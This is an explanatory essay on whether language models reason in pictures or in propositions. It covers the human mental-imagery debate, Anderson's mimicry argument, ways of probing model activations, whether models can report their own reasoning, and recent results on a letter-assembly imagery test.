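# Whether language models reason in images or in propositions, and whether they can report how they reason

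## Pictures, propositions and what the question means for a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The question of whether it reasons in images or in propositions is about format, meaning the form in which it holds information rather than the content of that information. For example, a traveller can learn that Lyon is south of Dijon from either a map or a sentence, but the different format of the map lets the traveller work out further things that the sentence does not.

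Psychologists have argued since the early 1970s over whether a person who imagines a scene has something like a picture in the head or something closer to a written description. Language models revived the argument in the 2020s, when some began to pass tests that seemed to require mental pictures. In one of these tests, from 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah had people assemble letters in their imagination and name the resulting shape. A second question is whether models can report how they reason, since a model will readily describe how it reached an answer, but that description may have little to do with how it actually did so.

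### A cup, a plate and three formats

Suppose a person or a machine has to store the fact that a cup stands 30 centimetres to the left of a plate.

It could store a drawing, with a small circle for the cup, a large one for the plate and a gap between them. The parts of a pictorial representation stand for parts of the thing shown, and the distances among them match distances in the thing. In setting out a picture theory of imagery, Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) offer a test: any part of a picture of a car shows some part of the car, whereas the word "my" is part of the phrase "my car" but not part of the car. They also point out that a picture cannot show a shape without giving it a size and an orientation. Similarly, an artist who knows only that the cup is somewhere to the left still has to draw it in a particular place.

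The system could instead store LEFT-OF(cup, plate). A propositional representation combines separate symbols according to rules, as a sentence does, and can be true or false. Swapping the two nouns changes the claim, while scrambling the symbols leaves no claim at all. The formula doesn't specify a distance, whether 30 centimetres or any other. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, gives the classical marks of a proposition as abstractness, a truth value and rules of formation. Because propositions are abstract, most theories of this type would store "The cup is to the left of the plate" and its French translation as one proposition, even though they are different strings of words. Anderson therefore calls it a fundamental mistake to equate "propositional" with "verbal".

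Or the system could keep a voltage that is 3 volts when the gap is 30 centimetres and 4 volts when the gap is 40. This is an analog representation, in which one quantity represents another by rising and falling with it. It isn't a picture, because no part of the voltage stands for the cup. A stored number isn't always analog, either. The formula DISTANCE(cup, plate, 30) is still a proposition, because the numeral "30" is a symbol whose meaning somebody has to look up, and the numeral itself doesn't grow or shrink with the gap.

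If the cup moves another 10 centimetres to the left, the drawing changes, including the gap between the cup and everything else in it, and the voltage rises by a volt, but LEFT-OF(cup, plate) stays the same. Much of the experimental work on format uses this difference by testing whether a system's behaviour varies with some quantity that the question did not strictly require it to consider.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Imagery* notes that psychologists came to use "analog" for everything on the picture side of their dispute, and "propositional" for what are really sentences in an inner code. The narrower sense of "analog" is more useful for computers, because a network can track a magnitude without having anything like a picture.

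### What people do when they imagine

The modern dispute began with a timing experiment. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed an armlike figure made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two figures were the same object in orientations up to 180 degrees apart, in steps of 20 degrees. In the other half, one figure was a mirror image of the other, so people could not tell them apart by spotting a feature that only one of them had. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and were wrong only 3.2 percent of the time.

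When the two figures had the same orientation, subjects took about one second to correctly answer "same". The time increased linearly with the angle between the figures, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average speed of this "mental rotation" at roughly 60 degrees a second. The subjects said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, though Shepard and Metzler warned that such reports need caution.

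The people in this experiment treated whatever they were turning as three-dimensional, which counts against the crudest picture theory, in which they turn a flat inner picture. Half of the "same" pairs differed by a rotation of the drawing on the page, and the rest by a rotation of the solid object in depth, which distorts the drawing in a complicated way. A person turning a flat picture should have found the second kind harder, but it took no longer.

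After Shepard's work on angle, Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist at Harvard, studied distance. If people scan across a mental image, a longer scan should take more time, and in 1973 he found that it did. Kosslyn and colleagues later conceded that this experiment was seriously flawed because the longer scans also passed over more items. A person with no picture, only a network of linked statements, might have needed more time because there were more links to follow. Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser published a better test in 1978. People learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, including a hut, a tree and a rock. The experimenters placed the objects so that the distances between the 21 possible pairs all differed by at least half a centimetre. People then imagined the map, focused on one named object, heard the name of a second and pressed a button when they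 "arrived" there. They took longer to press it when the objects were farther apart.

A second group imagined the same map but only had to decide whether the second object was on it, without having to consult the image. Distance had no effect for them. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence that the first group used the image itself to answer, and that the image was not just a by-product of a hidden, sentence-like process.

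Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critic of inner pictures, had opened the dispute in 1973. He argued in part, as philosophers had before him, that a picture is useless unless someone looks at it, so an inner picture seems to need an inner viewer, and then one has to explain how that viewer sees. He proposed instead that a mental image is a structured description of a scene, in the same inner code as a person's other beliefs.

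Pylyshyn later gave a simpler answer to the timing results, in 1981 and again in 2002. He argued that people know, even if they can't put it into words, that the eye takes longer to travel further. When asked to scan an imagined map, they understand the request as "behave as you would if you were looking at the real one", so they take longer over longer distances. On his account, the delay comes from this tacit knowledge and is not evidence of an inner space. He thought the subjects were sincerely trying to follow a peculiar instruction, not faking.

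The tacit-knowledge account also fits the results from Kosslyn's second group, who were not told to act out a scan and so had nothing to act out. Experiments by Charles Richman and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the account some further support. They labelled a distance on a map as either 80 miles or 20 miles while keeping the distance on the map the same. People tended to take longer when the label was 80 miles, whereas a steady scan across a real picture would take the same time with either label. This shows that beliefs affect the timings, which is all Pylyshyn needed for his doubt. It does not refute inner pictures, since people might slow their scanning to suit what they believe.

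By the 1990s much of the argument had moved to the brain, where studies found a good deal of overlap between the areas active in seeing and those active in imagining. This overlap is hard to explain if imagining is a kind of describing. Kosslyn declared victory in 1994, and again in 2015 with Joel Pearson in a paper subtitled "Ending the imagery debate". Their claim was narrower than the subtitle suggests. They argued that people do not rely on propositions alone but can use at least one other format, a depictive one, and that researchers should move on to cataloguing the formats people have. This does not imply that people use pictures every time they say they are picturing something. It is also unclear how people with aphantasia, who report no conscious mental images, manage many of the tasks that supposedly need them.

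Some theorists instead treat imagining as a kind of activity. In their view, a person who imagines a cat goes through some of the motions of looking for one, with no cat there and no stored image or description to inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the debate's narrow focus on pictures and descriptions to its origins in the 1970s, when both leading sides assumed that the mind processes symbols like the computers of the day. Language models do not work like those computers, so we should not assume that one of these two accounts must fit them.

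### Anderson's mimicry argument

During this debate, John Anderson, a psychologist then at Yale, argued that the two sides could not settle the matter with the evidence they were using. He started from the premise, which Pylyshyn also accepted, that a representation predicts behaviour only in combination with a process that works on it. An experiment can therefore test only the two together.

In a theory with three stages, a person first sees a stimulus x and encodes it in some format, giving E(x). A process T then transforms E(x), for instance by rotating it. Finally, a stage D converts the result into a response, so the theory predicts the response D(T(E(x))).

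Next take a rival format, and suppose there is a translation f that turns every state in the first format into a state in the second without merging any two that were distinct. Because f loses nothing, it has an inverse, f⁻¹, which translates back. Build the rival theory as follows:

- Its encoding is E followed by f.
- Its process translates back with f⁻¹, applies T and translates forward again with f.
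- Its last stage translates back with f⁻¹ and then applies D.

When the stages run in order, each f cancels with an f⁻¹, leaving D(T(E(x))). The second theory therefore predicts the same response as the first to every stimulus. Its process compensates for its different format, so no list of right and wrong answers can distinguish the two theories.

Response times alone can't decide between the two theories. Translating back and forth might take longer, but one can choose the compensating process to match the times as well. Suppose a picture theorist says that people turn an inner image at 60 degrees a second and need one more second for everything else. A pair of figures 80 degrees apart should then take about 2.3 seconds. A description theorist can say that people store the formula ANGLE(figure, 80) and run a routine that lowers the number by one, checks for a match, and repeats, at 60 steps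 a second. With the same extra second, that also comes to about 2.3 seconds, and at 180 degrees both theories predict four seconds.

An obvious objection to the second routine is that nobody would have thought of it without the data in hand, since a description could go from 80 to 0 in a single move instead of one step at a time. Kosslyn and colleagues granted that theories without images could accommodate the rotation results, but called them "Rube Goldberg" models, patched together after the fact, and pointed out that picture theories had predicted the effects. This objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because a picture does not require slow rotation either. A computer can redraw an image at a new angle without passing through the angles in between. Picture theorists and description theorists both have to add the assumption that the turning is steady. The assumption is a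 natural one for picture theorists because physical objects turn that way, though Pylyshyn would answer that people know this about physical objects too.

Anderson also illustrated the flexibility from the other side. Pylyshyn had objected that when people forget part of an image, they tend to lose a meaningful part, which would not happen with an ordinary picture. Anderson responded with a deliberately brazen picture theory. It stored a chessboard as several overlapping arrays of coloured dots, each covering a meaningful cluster of pieces, and attached strings of words such as "knight attacks king". Losing one array then means losing a meaningful part. The theory still stores pictures, and it meets the objection by the way it divides and labels them.

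Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological data, psychologists would not be able to establish whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional. He allowed that parsimony and efficiency might help with a coarser question, whether people have one code for everything or separate codes for sights and words. His critics disputed the proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most observers came to find it not very interesting, a special case of the general point that any theory can be reconciled with any evidence if its defenders may add whatever assumptions they like. That seems fair as a philosophical verdict, but the argument is still useful as a practical warning. Anyone who infers a format from a language model's score on an imagery test has to say what process they are assuming, and why a different combination of format and process could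 not have produced the same score.

### Where a language model could keep a picture

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. At each layer the model recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. After the model processes "the cup is to the left of the plate", for example, the vector at "plate" can carry information about the cup. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the computation runs again to produce the next token.

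Two kinds of model matter for questions about imagery. Text-only models are trained without images, while vision-language models are trained on both text and images. A vision-language model converts images into vectors that it can process along with the vectors for words. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 accepted only text, but its successor, GPT-4, could also accept images.

There are therefore two places to look for a format. One is the text a model writes. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers measure the length of this chain in reasoning tokens. The steps may be ordinary sentences, coordinates, or a small diagram made of keyboard characters.

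In a diagram drawn on a grid 20 characters wide, a C for the cup might sit directly above a P for the plate. A human reader sees the letters as neighbours, but the model receives one long line of tokens in which most of a row separates them. Pylyshyn made much the same complaint about Kosslyn's computer simulation of imagery, which displayed crude pictures built from characters. He argued that the arrays inside the machine looked like pictures only because people printed them out for human eyes. So a chain of thought can contain something we see as a picture without the model using it as one. Whether the model uses it as a picture depends on what it computes from those tokens.

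The other place is the activations. Anderson thought that only physiology could decide the matter, and psychologists in 1978 had very little physiological evidence. By contrast, anyone who has a language model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training that govern its computation, can record every activation as the model works. (If a company keeps the parameters private, only its own staff can do this.) Researchers usually use a probe, a simple model trained to read one piece of information out of the activations. If a probe can recover the distance between the cup and the plate, the activations contain that distance in some form.

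They may contain much that never appears in the model's answers. The University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* describes work on the memory-retrieval patterns inside transformers, the type of network described above. Those patterns predict how long people's eyes rest on particular words as they read, although nobody trained the networks to do this.

Anderson's point about pairs still applies. A probe shows that information is present and that the probe can read it, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations so that they encode a different distance, let the computation continue, and see whether the answer changes to match. A network has no inner viewer to worry about. Researchers can disturb the spatial arrangement of what earlier layers computed and see whether later layers use it.

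Reaction times, the main evidence in the dispute about humans, have no simple counterpart in language models. A model that answers in a single token passes through the same layers whether the figures are 20 or 160 degrees apart, so it cannot take longer over the harder pair. Only a model that writes out its reasoning can do more computation for one problem than for another, and the number of reasoning tokens is then the closest equivalent to reaction time. Pylyshyn's objection applies especially strongly to this measure, because a model trained on human writing has had ample opportunity to learn that bigger rotations are supposed to take more effort.

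Language models trained only on text don't necessarily think in something like sentences. One reason is that what a system takes in does not determine how it stores it. Pylyshyn believed that people take in light and end up with descriptions. It is just as possible to take in descriptions and end up with something like a map, as Kosslyn's island shows. The distances between every two of its seven objects can be written as 21 statements in words and numerals. Together they fix the map, except for which way up it goes and whether it is mirrored. A system that had to predict such statements could memorise all 21, or it could store two coordinates for each object, 14 numbers in all, and calculate any distance from those. For a hundred cities, it would have to store 4,950 distances or 200 coordinates. Training to predict text can therefore favour something map-like because it is compact. Researchers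 can find out whether this has happened in a given model only by examining it.

Words are not propositions either. Anderson's brazen picture theory used strings of words throughout, yet he insisted that it contained nothing propositional. To show that a text-only model holds propositions, someone would have to find representations in it that stay the same when the wording changes, that distinguish "the cup is left of the plate" from "the plate is left of the cup", and that combine by rules. Training on text does not establish that a model has such representations, so researchers have to test for them.

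It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that activations are analog because their values vary more or less continuously. A list of numbers can encode symbols just as well as it can track a distance. A talk abstract from CFCUL, a centre for the philosophy of science in Lisbon, observes that transformers now beat networks with built-in visual structure at many image-classifying tasks, and takes this as some support for Pylyshyn, since "linguistic" models turn out to be good at visual work. But calling them "linguistic" here presupposes that they represent images as descriptions. Although engineers developed transformers for language, a transformer that sorts photographs processes vectors computed from patches of the photographs, and it remains an open question whether those vectors amount to descriptions, pictures or neither.

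### Whether a model can say how it did it

People can be asked how they reason, but their answers can be wrong. Shepard and Metzler's subjects said that they had rotated the objects in their minds, and their response times fit that account. In 1977, however, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which did lasting damage to confidence that people's reports match how they think. They reviewed experiments, some of them their own, in which people explained their behaviour fluently and wrongly. In one, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, all of them identical. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

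Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they chose, what they were attending to and how they felt. They argued that people often lack access to the process that produced the choice, and instead explain it with a plausible theory about why a person would choose such a thing. If an observer who only hears the situation described gives the same explanation as the person who was in it, the person's explanation is no evidence of inside knowledge. Other psychologists thought this view too sweeping. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite well on what passes through their attention if they speak while they are working, and do worse when someone asks them afterwards for reasons.

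This worry is greater for a language model, because it has trained on a vast number of human explanations, including many accounts of people picturing things. We would therefore expect a model to report turning a figure around in its mind whether or not anything in it resembled rotation. We would also expect that report if the model did rotate something but had no access to that fact. The report alone is therefore almost no evidence of how the model reasoned. Stronger support would come from evidence that the process caused the report, so that a different process would have led to a different report, and that the model has information about itself that an observer with the same record of its behaviour would lack. Researchers reserve the word "introspection" for something like this, though they disagree about the exact criteria.

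A language model's report of how it reasons may not match the format it uses. A model could use a map of the island but report having none, or it could report an inner map while working from a list of distances. Even an accurate report might be right only by chance, if the model drew it from what people generally say about maps.

### Treating a model as an experimental subject

Psychologists have spent a century designing experiments to study the human mind, which they cannot inspect directly, without trusting people's accounts of their own thinking, so it was natural to try the same experiments on language models. Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) made the case for this in a short commentary, *Probing the psychology of AI models*. Developers usually judge models by benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions. A high score, they argued, has rarely meant that a system performs at a human level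 more broadly, and many benchmarks contain accidental regularities that let a system get the right answer for the wrong reason. Psychologists instead design experiments so that different ways of solving a problem produce different patterns of success and error.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only on text, twelve classic puzzles from the psychology of reasoning. It got six right, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make, so it seemed to reason much like a person. Binz and Schulz then altered the puzzles. One shows four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly answered A and 7, but when the cards were listed as 4, 7, A, K, it wrongly answered A and K. In another puzzle, it was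 told that 15 percent of a city's cabs were blue and 85 percent were green. It put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20 percent, although those figures leave no black cabs.

Binz and Schulz suspected that the model's training text contained the famous puzzles, or close relatives of them. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, similarly warned that human-like biases in a model's answers may just be reproduced from human-made content. The problem is at least as bad for imagery, since mental rotation and map scanning are standard topics in introductory psychology textbooks. To get around it, Binz and Schulz generated new problems by computer. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but not quite as well as people, and in a further set of gambles it showed three of the six human biases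 they looked for. These mixed results are more informative than those from the twelve puzzles, and they give less support to the idea of a humanlike mind.

Shiffrin and Mitchell called the study an admirable first step but said it had not explained why GPT-3 succeeded in some cases and failed in others. They were forgiving about this, because psychologists have been running such experiments on people for over a hundred years and still have a long way to go. They also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to use the explicit strategies that some people use on the card puzzle, trying the possibilities one after another, because that requires working memory, which GPT-3 lacked. This last objection is out of date, because a model that writes out its reasoning can consult what it has written, which serves at least part of the purpose of working memory. The other objections still apply to newer models.

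Tests designed for people also build in human assumptions about which tasks are hard. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) recommend starting from what a model was trained to do, which is predict text, and working out which tasks should be easy or hard for a system trained to do that. Using this approach, they found that models of the time had weaknesses on tasks as simple as counting words or reversing a list. If a person couldn't reverse a short list, a psychologist would suspect a memory problem, but that diagnosis would probably be wrong for a language model. It might also be wrong to conclude that a model that passes a test of imagery has the faculty the test measures in people.

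Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*, sort the borrowed methods by the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Format belongs to the second level. Behavioural experiments on format face Anderson's problem that differences in processing can compensate for differences in representation. Recordings of activations may find information that the system never uses. With a language model, an experimenter can use both methods on the same subject and can rerun it from an identical starting state with a single number changed, which nobody has done with a person.

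## Assembling letters in the imagination

In the best-known item in the letter-assembly test of 1989, a person imagines turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left, so that its straight side lies flat and its curve arches over the top, then attaching a capital J to the middle of the flat side. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions have nothing to do with umbrellas, so a person who gives that answer has apparently worked out what shape the pieces make and recognised it. Many psychologists took this to require a mental picture, but some language models now do the task better than the average person.

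### The 1989 experiments

Finke, Pinker and Farah wrote *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989) in response to a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Chambers and Reisberg. Chambers and Reisberg showed people drawings that can be seen in two ways, such as a figure that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and asked them to form a mental image of the drawing and try to see it the other way. None of them could, although they succeeded when they drew the figure from memory and looked at their own drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image comes with an interpretation that can't be changed.

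Finke and colleagues suspected that people could find new things in a mental image if the shapes were simple enough. They described the shapes in words so that nobody could spot the answer in a drawing. In their first experiment, twelve undergraduates mentally joined or superimposed pairs of familiar shapes, such as an H and an X, and reported any new shapes they noticed. Together they found 120 geometric forms and 39 symbols or objects, including a tilted hourglass in the H and X.

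The same students then transformed shapes step by step. In one item, they imagined a Y, added a small circle at the bottom and a horizontal line halfway up, and turned the whole thing upside down to make a stick figure. The students named the result and then drew what they had imagined, so the experimenters could check for guessing. In 43 of the 72 trials the drawing was correct, and in 25 of those the student had already named the intended object. In the 14 trials where the drawing was badly wrong, nobody had named it. If students had been guessing from the list of parts, they should sometimes have named the object even with the parts in the wrong places.

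The umbrella comes from the last experiment, in which twelve new students had to guess the object after every step. Nobody guessed any of the objects after the first step. After the second, there were three correct guesses in 72 trials, all for an hourglass that needed only one more rotation. When students built the final shape correctly, they named it in 23 of 48 trials, but the rate varied widely between objects. The umbrella, the example usually quoted, was one of the easiest, with ten correct answers from eleven good constructions. A musical note got eight from nine, while ten good constructions of a yield sign or a clock face produced no correct answers.

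Finke and colleagues concluded that mental images contain geometric information, a weaker claim than that they are pictures. They imagined two machines that view a checkerboard through a camera. Each stores the pattern of light as a grid of numbers and records what it recognises, perhaps an X. One machine then erases the grid, while the other keeps it. If someone later asks whether the board also contained a tilted plus sign, only the machine that kept the grid can find out. Finke and colleagues argued that people are like this machine. But a machine that kept a written list of the occupied squares, which is not a picture, could answer just as well.

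In a 1990 book, Finke went further and called this kind of task "virtually impossible" to do without imagery. Language models challenge this stronger claim.

### Sixty items, a hundred people and a group of models

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave the task to language models. They kept twelve items from 1989, with clearer wording, and wrote 48 new ones. The abstract of the 1989 paper includes the umbrella item and its answer, so a model may well have read them during training.

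One of the new items starts with two lowercase o's side by side, which move together until they just touch. A third o then goes on top, touching the figure in the centre. At this stage, the circles could still become many different things. The last step adds a lowercase v that touches the bottom of the figure in the centre. The result is a small pyramid of three circles above two lines that meet at a point, which could be a bunch of balloons, a bouquet of flowers or an ice cream with three scoops.

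The human participants were 100 adults in the United States, who each did 15 of the 60 items and were not allowed to draw. They heard recorded instructions, because seeing a printed "d" might have affected the "d" they imagined. To prevent mishearing, the speaker said things like "B, as in Bravo". The models received the instructions as text.

Since many items have several reasonable answers, McCarty and Morales recruited another 376 people as graders. Graders saw a drawing of the finished shape with an answer from a person or model, and rated how well the drawing represented the answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). About five recruited graders rated each of the 1,911 different answers. McCarty and Morales also rated every answer themselves, and the final mark was the average of their mean and the recruited graders' mean.

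The authors added their own grades because the outside graders kept giving high marks to answers that only repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. The correction is sensible, but it gives half the weight to two people who designed the items and knew what each was meant to be.

### How well the models did

McCarty and Morales released a first version of the paper in September 2025 and later revised it. The revised version gives these mean scores:

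| Who took the test | Model released | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), high reasoning | August 2025 | 3.35 |
| o3 (OpenAI), high reasoning | April 2025 | 3.13 |
| People | n/a | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images at each step | April 2025 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | August 2025 | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 1.58 |

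The comparison includes no models released in 2026, since its newest is Gemini 3 Pro. The lowest grade on the scale is 1, so Qwen 3 failed almost completely.

o3's lead over people is less secure than it looks. If o3 and people were equally good at the task, a gap this large would still turn up by chance with a probability of .0067. Researchers usually count anything below .05 as significant. But McCarty and Morales made many comparisons, each of which is another opportunity for a fluke, so they set a stricter threshold of .0028, which o3 misses.

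The September version gave a probability below .00001 for o3, using a different statistical test. That test compares proportions of successes, and the published figures fit only if it counted points instead of answers. o3 gave 180 answers, worth up to 900 points, and earned about 577. The test treated this as 577 successes in 900 independent attempts, so an answer marked 4 out of 5 counted as four successes and one failure. This makes the sample look about five times as large as it is. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have larger leads, of 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the claim that the best models do at least as well as the average person doesn't depend on o3.

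The models always offered a guess, but that can't explain much of why they scored higher than people. People said "I don't know" or something similar in 54 of 1,500 answers. If each of those 54 answers had earned an average mark instead of the lowest one, the human mean would have risen by less than a tenth of a point.

Memorised answers do not explain GPT-5's lead either. In the September version, GPT-5 earned 77 percent of the available points on the old items and 65 percent on the new ones. People's scores also fell, from 63 to 53 percent, so the new items are probably harder. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell much further, from 74 to 48 percent, as one might expect if it had memorised some of the old answers. But it took the test only once, and the old set has only twelve items.

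In the conference poster *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) reported that people and models showed radically different patterns of mistakes on many of the items, a difference that the averages conceal. Different models tended to agree on an answer more than different people did, though individual human answers often received higher marks. Both people and models sometimes misunderstood an intermediate step. On one item, a balloon with a string and a bow could become a stick person if the proportions were off. These differences suggest that models do the task differently from people, whatever format either uses.

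### Whether the task needs a picture

The results make it hard to hold three beliefs at once: that the task requires mental pictures, that language models have none, and that some language models can do the task. McCarty and Morales keep the last two and suggest that the task doesn't require pictures. If they are right, success on the task is no longer good evidence that a person or a model has used mental pictures, though people may still use them to do it.

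We can test whether the umbrella item needs a picture by working it out with coordinates. Let the straight side of the D run from (0, 0) up to (0, 2), with the curve reaching its furthest point at (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves any point (x, y) to (−y, x). The straight side now lies flat between (0, 0) and (−2, 0), and the furthest point of the curve is at (−1, 1), directly above the middle of that side. The J hangs from the middle, at (−1, 0), and runs straight down before it hooks to the left. The result is a dome with a flat base and a shaft that descends from the centre and ends in a hook, a description that fits an umbrella.

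Each of these steps is a statement that can be true or false, so the method is propositional. However, the last step is harder than it looks here. Someone who already knows that the answer is "umbrella" will pick out the features that umbrellas have, whereas a solver has to find the umbrella among thousands of familiar objects. Finke and colleagues thought their students could not have done this by trial and error, because the chance of picking an umbrella to test was close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for a student with a few seconds to answer, but much less safe for a model that can write thousands of reasoning tokens and check one candidate after another.

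A defender of mental images could reply that hardly anyone rotates coordinates in their head, and that even people who are given coordinates may turn them into an image. In a 1985 study by Hollins, which Finke and colleagues describe, people imagined a grid and filled in squares as the experimenter read out their coordinates. They could say what the pattern showed, such as a dog or a telephone, about half the time. The reply is plausible as an account of how people do the letter task, but Finke claimed that the task is close to impossible any other way, and the coordinate method counts against that.

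Slezak (1991), in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, also questioned what the task showed in people. He objected that Finke and colleagues had described their shapes in words, while Chambers and Reisberg had let people see theirs. Reading a book, he argued, leaves something very different in memory from seeing the film. For his own experiment, he drew figures that look like one object upright and a different object after a quarter turn. People easily found the second object with the drawing in front of them, but every subject who was new to the task failed when they had to turn the figure in their imagination. Slezak reasoned that they should have succeeded if they had an inner picture they could turn and inspect, so he took the failure as support for Pylyshyn's view that images are symbols with their meanings already attached. He later acknowledged a 1992 finding by Peterson and colleagues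 that people could sometimes reinterpret Chambers and Reisberg's ambiguous figures.

Finke and colleagues had their own explanation for why people reinterpret imagined letters more easily than an imagined duck. To see the duck as a rabbit, a person has to change which end is the front and what each part is at the same time. With the umbrella, the instructions have already specified where each part goes and which way it faces, so the person only has to find a new name for the whole. If they are right, the letter task is unusually well suited to a system that works from descriptions, because the description already supplies most of the geometric information.

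### People without mental images

People with aphantasia, whom McCarty and Morales put at 1 to 4 percent of the population, provide a more direct test. If the task required a conscious picture, they should fail it.

After the task, the 100 participants filled in the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to imagine various scenes and rate how vivid each image is. Totals run from 16, for no image at all, to 80. One participant scored 16 and came fifth out of 100. Three others with very weak imagery ranked 15th, 53rd and 56th. The seven people with the most vivid imagery ranged from 18th to 94th place. Across the whole group, vividness did not predict performance, and if anything the correlation was slightly negative (r = −.17, p = .094).

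The participant in fifth place is only one person, and each participant received a random set of 15 items, some easier than others. The larger studies that McCarty and Morales cite are stronger evidence. They found that people with aphantasia do about as well as others on a range of tasks that supposedly need imagery. In one 2024 study, by Kay and colleagues, people with aphantasia were slower at mental rotation but more accurate. People with aphantasia often say that they use verbal strategies, which would fit a propositional account, but Nisbett and Wilson taught psychologists to distrust this kind of report.

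Someone may also have an image without being aware of it. *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia*, a 2026 theory paper, notes that people with aphantasia can reactivate their visual cortex during imagery tasks, and argues that a conscious image requires a further process. Morales himself co-wrote a 2025 article that compared aphantasia to blindsight, a condition in which people respond correctly to things they say they can't see. If the comparison is right, the participant who came fifth may have had an image after all.

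Third, these people may lack only one kind of imagery. Object imagery is imagining what things look like, including their colour and texture. Spatial imagery is imagining where things are and how they are arranged. McCarty and Morales cite Farah's *Is visual imagery really visual?* (1987), which describes patients whose brain damage had taken away their conscious images but left their spatial reasoning intact. They also cite a 2021 study in which Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to draw scenes from memory. People with aphantasia remembered less about the objects but remembered the layout normally.

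This distinction makes the questionnaire results much less surprising. The questionnaire measures how vivid a person's images are, which mostly concerns how things look. The umbrella item only requires the dome to be above the shaft and the hook to be at the bottom, with no need for colour, texture or a particular size. Someone with normal spatial imagery should be able to do it even without object imagery, and having vivid object imagery need not make a person especially good at it. The result for aphantasia therefore counts against the need for a vivid inner picture, but it doesn't show that people solve the task with propositions.

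*The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) also covers performance tests and measurements of the nervous system as ways to measure imagery. Questionnaires are even less informative for language models, since a model can fill one in whether or not it has images. *Visual Imagination Networks in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compared models' answers with 1,776 responses from people. People's vividness ratings formed clusters that matched the eight scenes in the questionnaire, while the models' ratings barely clustered. This difference doesn't show what format the models use when they assemble letters.

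### Whether the models have pictures

The models that did well all have private parameters, so McCarty and Morales could not examine their activations and relied on general facts about how such models work. The models process vectors that are not visual in any obvious sense. They normally generate images only when asked, and the low price of their answers suggests that they were not doing so secretly. This is good evidence that the models did not produce image files along the way, but it does not rule out a picture-like arrangement in their activations.

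The models that beat people were also trained on many images. The abstract of the September version misleadingly calls the tested systems "text-only models". They received only text in the main experiment, but o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are all vision-language models.

The revised version considers three hypotheses. The first is purely propositional: the model combines facts and rules that it could have learned from text alone, such as that a capital J hooks to the left. The second is that the model reasons with propositions but learned some of the facts from images, much as someone might write an accurate description of an umbrella after looking at thousands of photographs. The third, the pictorial hypothesis, is that training on images has given the model something picture-like that it can transform and then recognise.

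Text-only models offer the best available test of the purely propositional account, because if text is enough, a sufficiently capable text-only model should pass. Every open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that McCarty and Morales tested failed. In the revised version, these included the text-only models Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In an earlier trial on the twelve old items, they tested five smaller models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.2. One of the Gemma models solved a single item, and the other four models solved none. All five are text-only, except possibly Llama 3.2, which Meta released in versions with and without vision.

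In these experiments, only models trained on images matched people. That favours the two hypotheses in which images matter, but only slightly, because the open-weight models were also weaker than GPT-5 at most other things. A lack of reasoning probably doesn't fully explain their failure, since DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b both write long chains of thought. The comparison lacks a text-only model as capable as GPT-5. If such a model passed, there would be little reason to think that images were necessary, and if it failed, the purely propositional account would be much harder to defend.

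Training on images is not enough by itself. GPT-4.1 accepts images but doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, and in the September version it earned 42 percent of the available points, compared with 55 percent for people. GPT-5's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned. It earned 67 percent at the highest setting, just under 60 at medium, about 51 at low and about 41 at minimal (the score of 2.04 in the table above).

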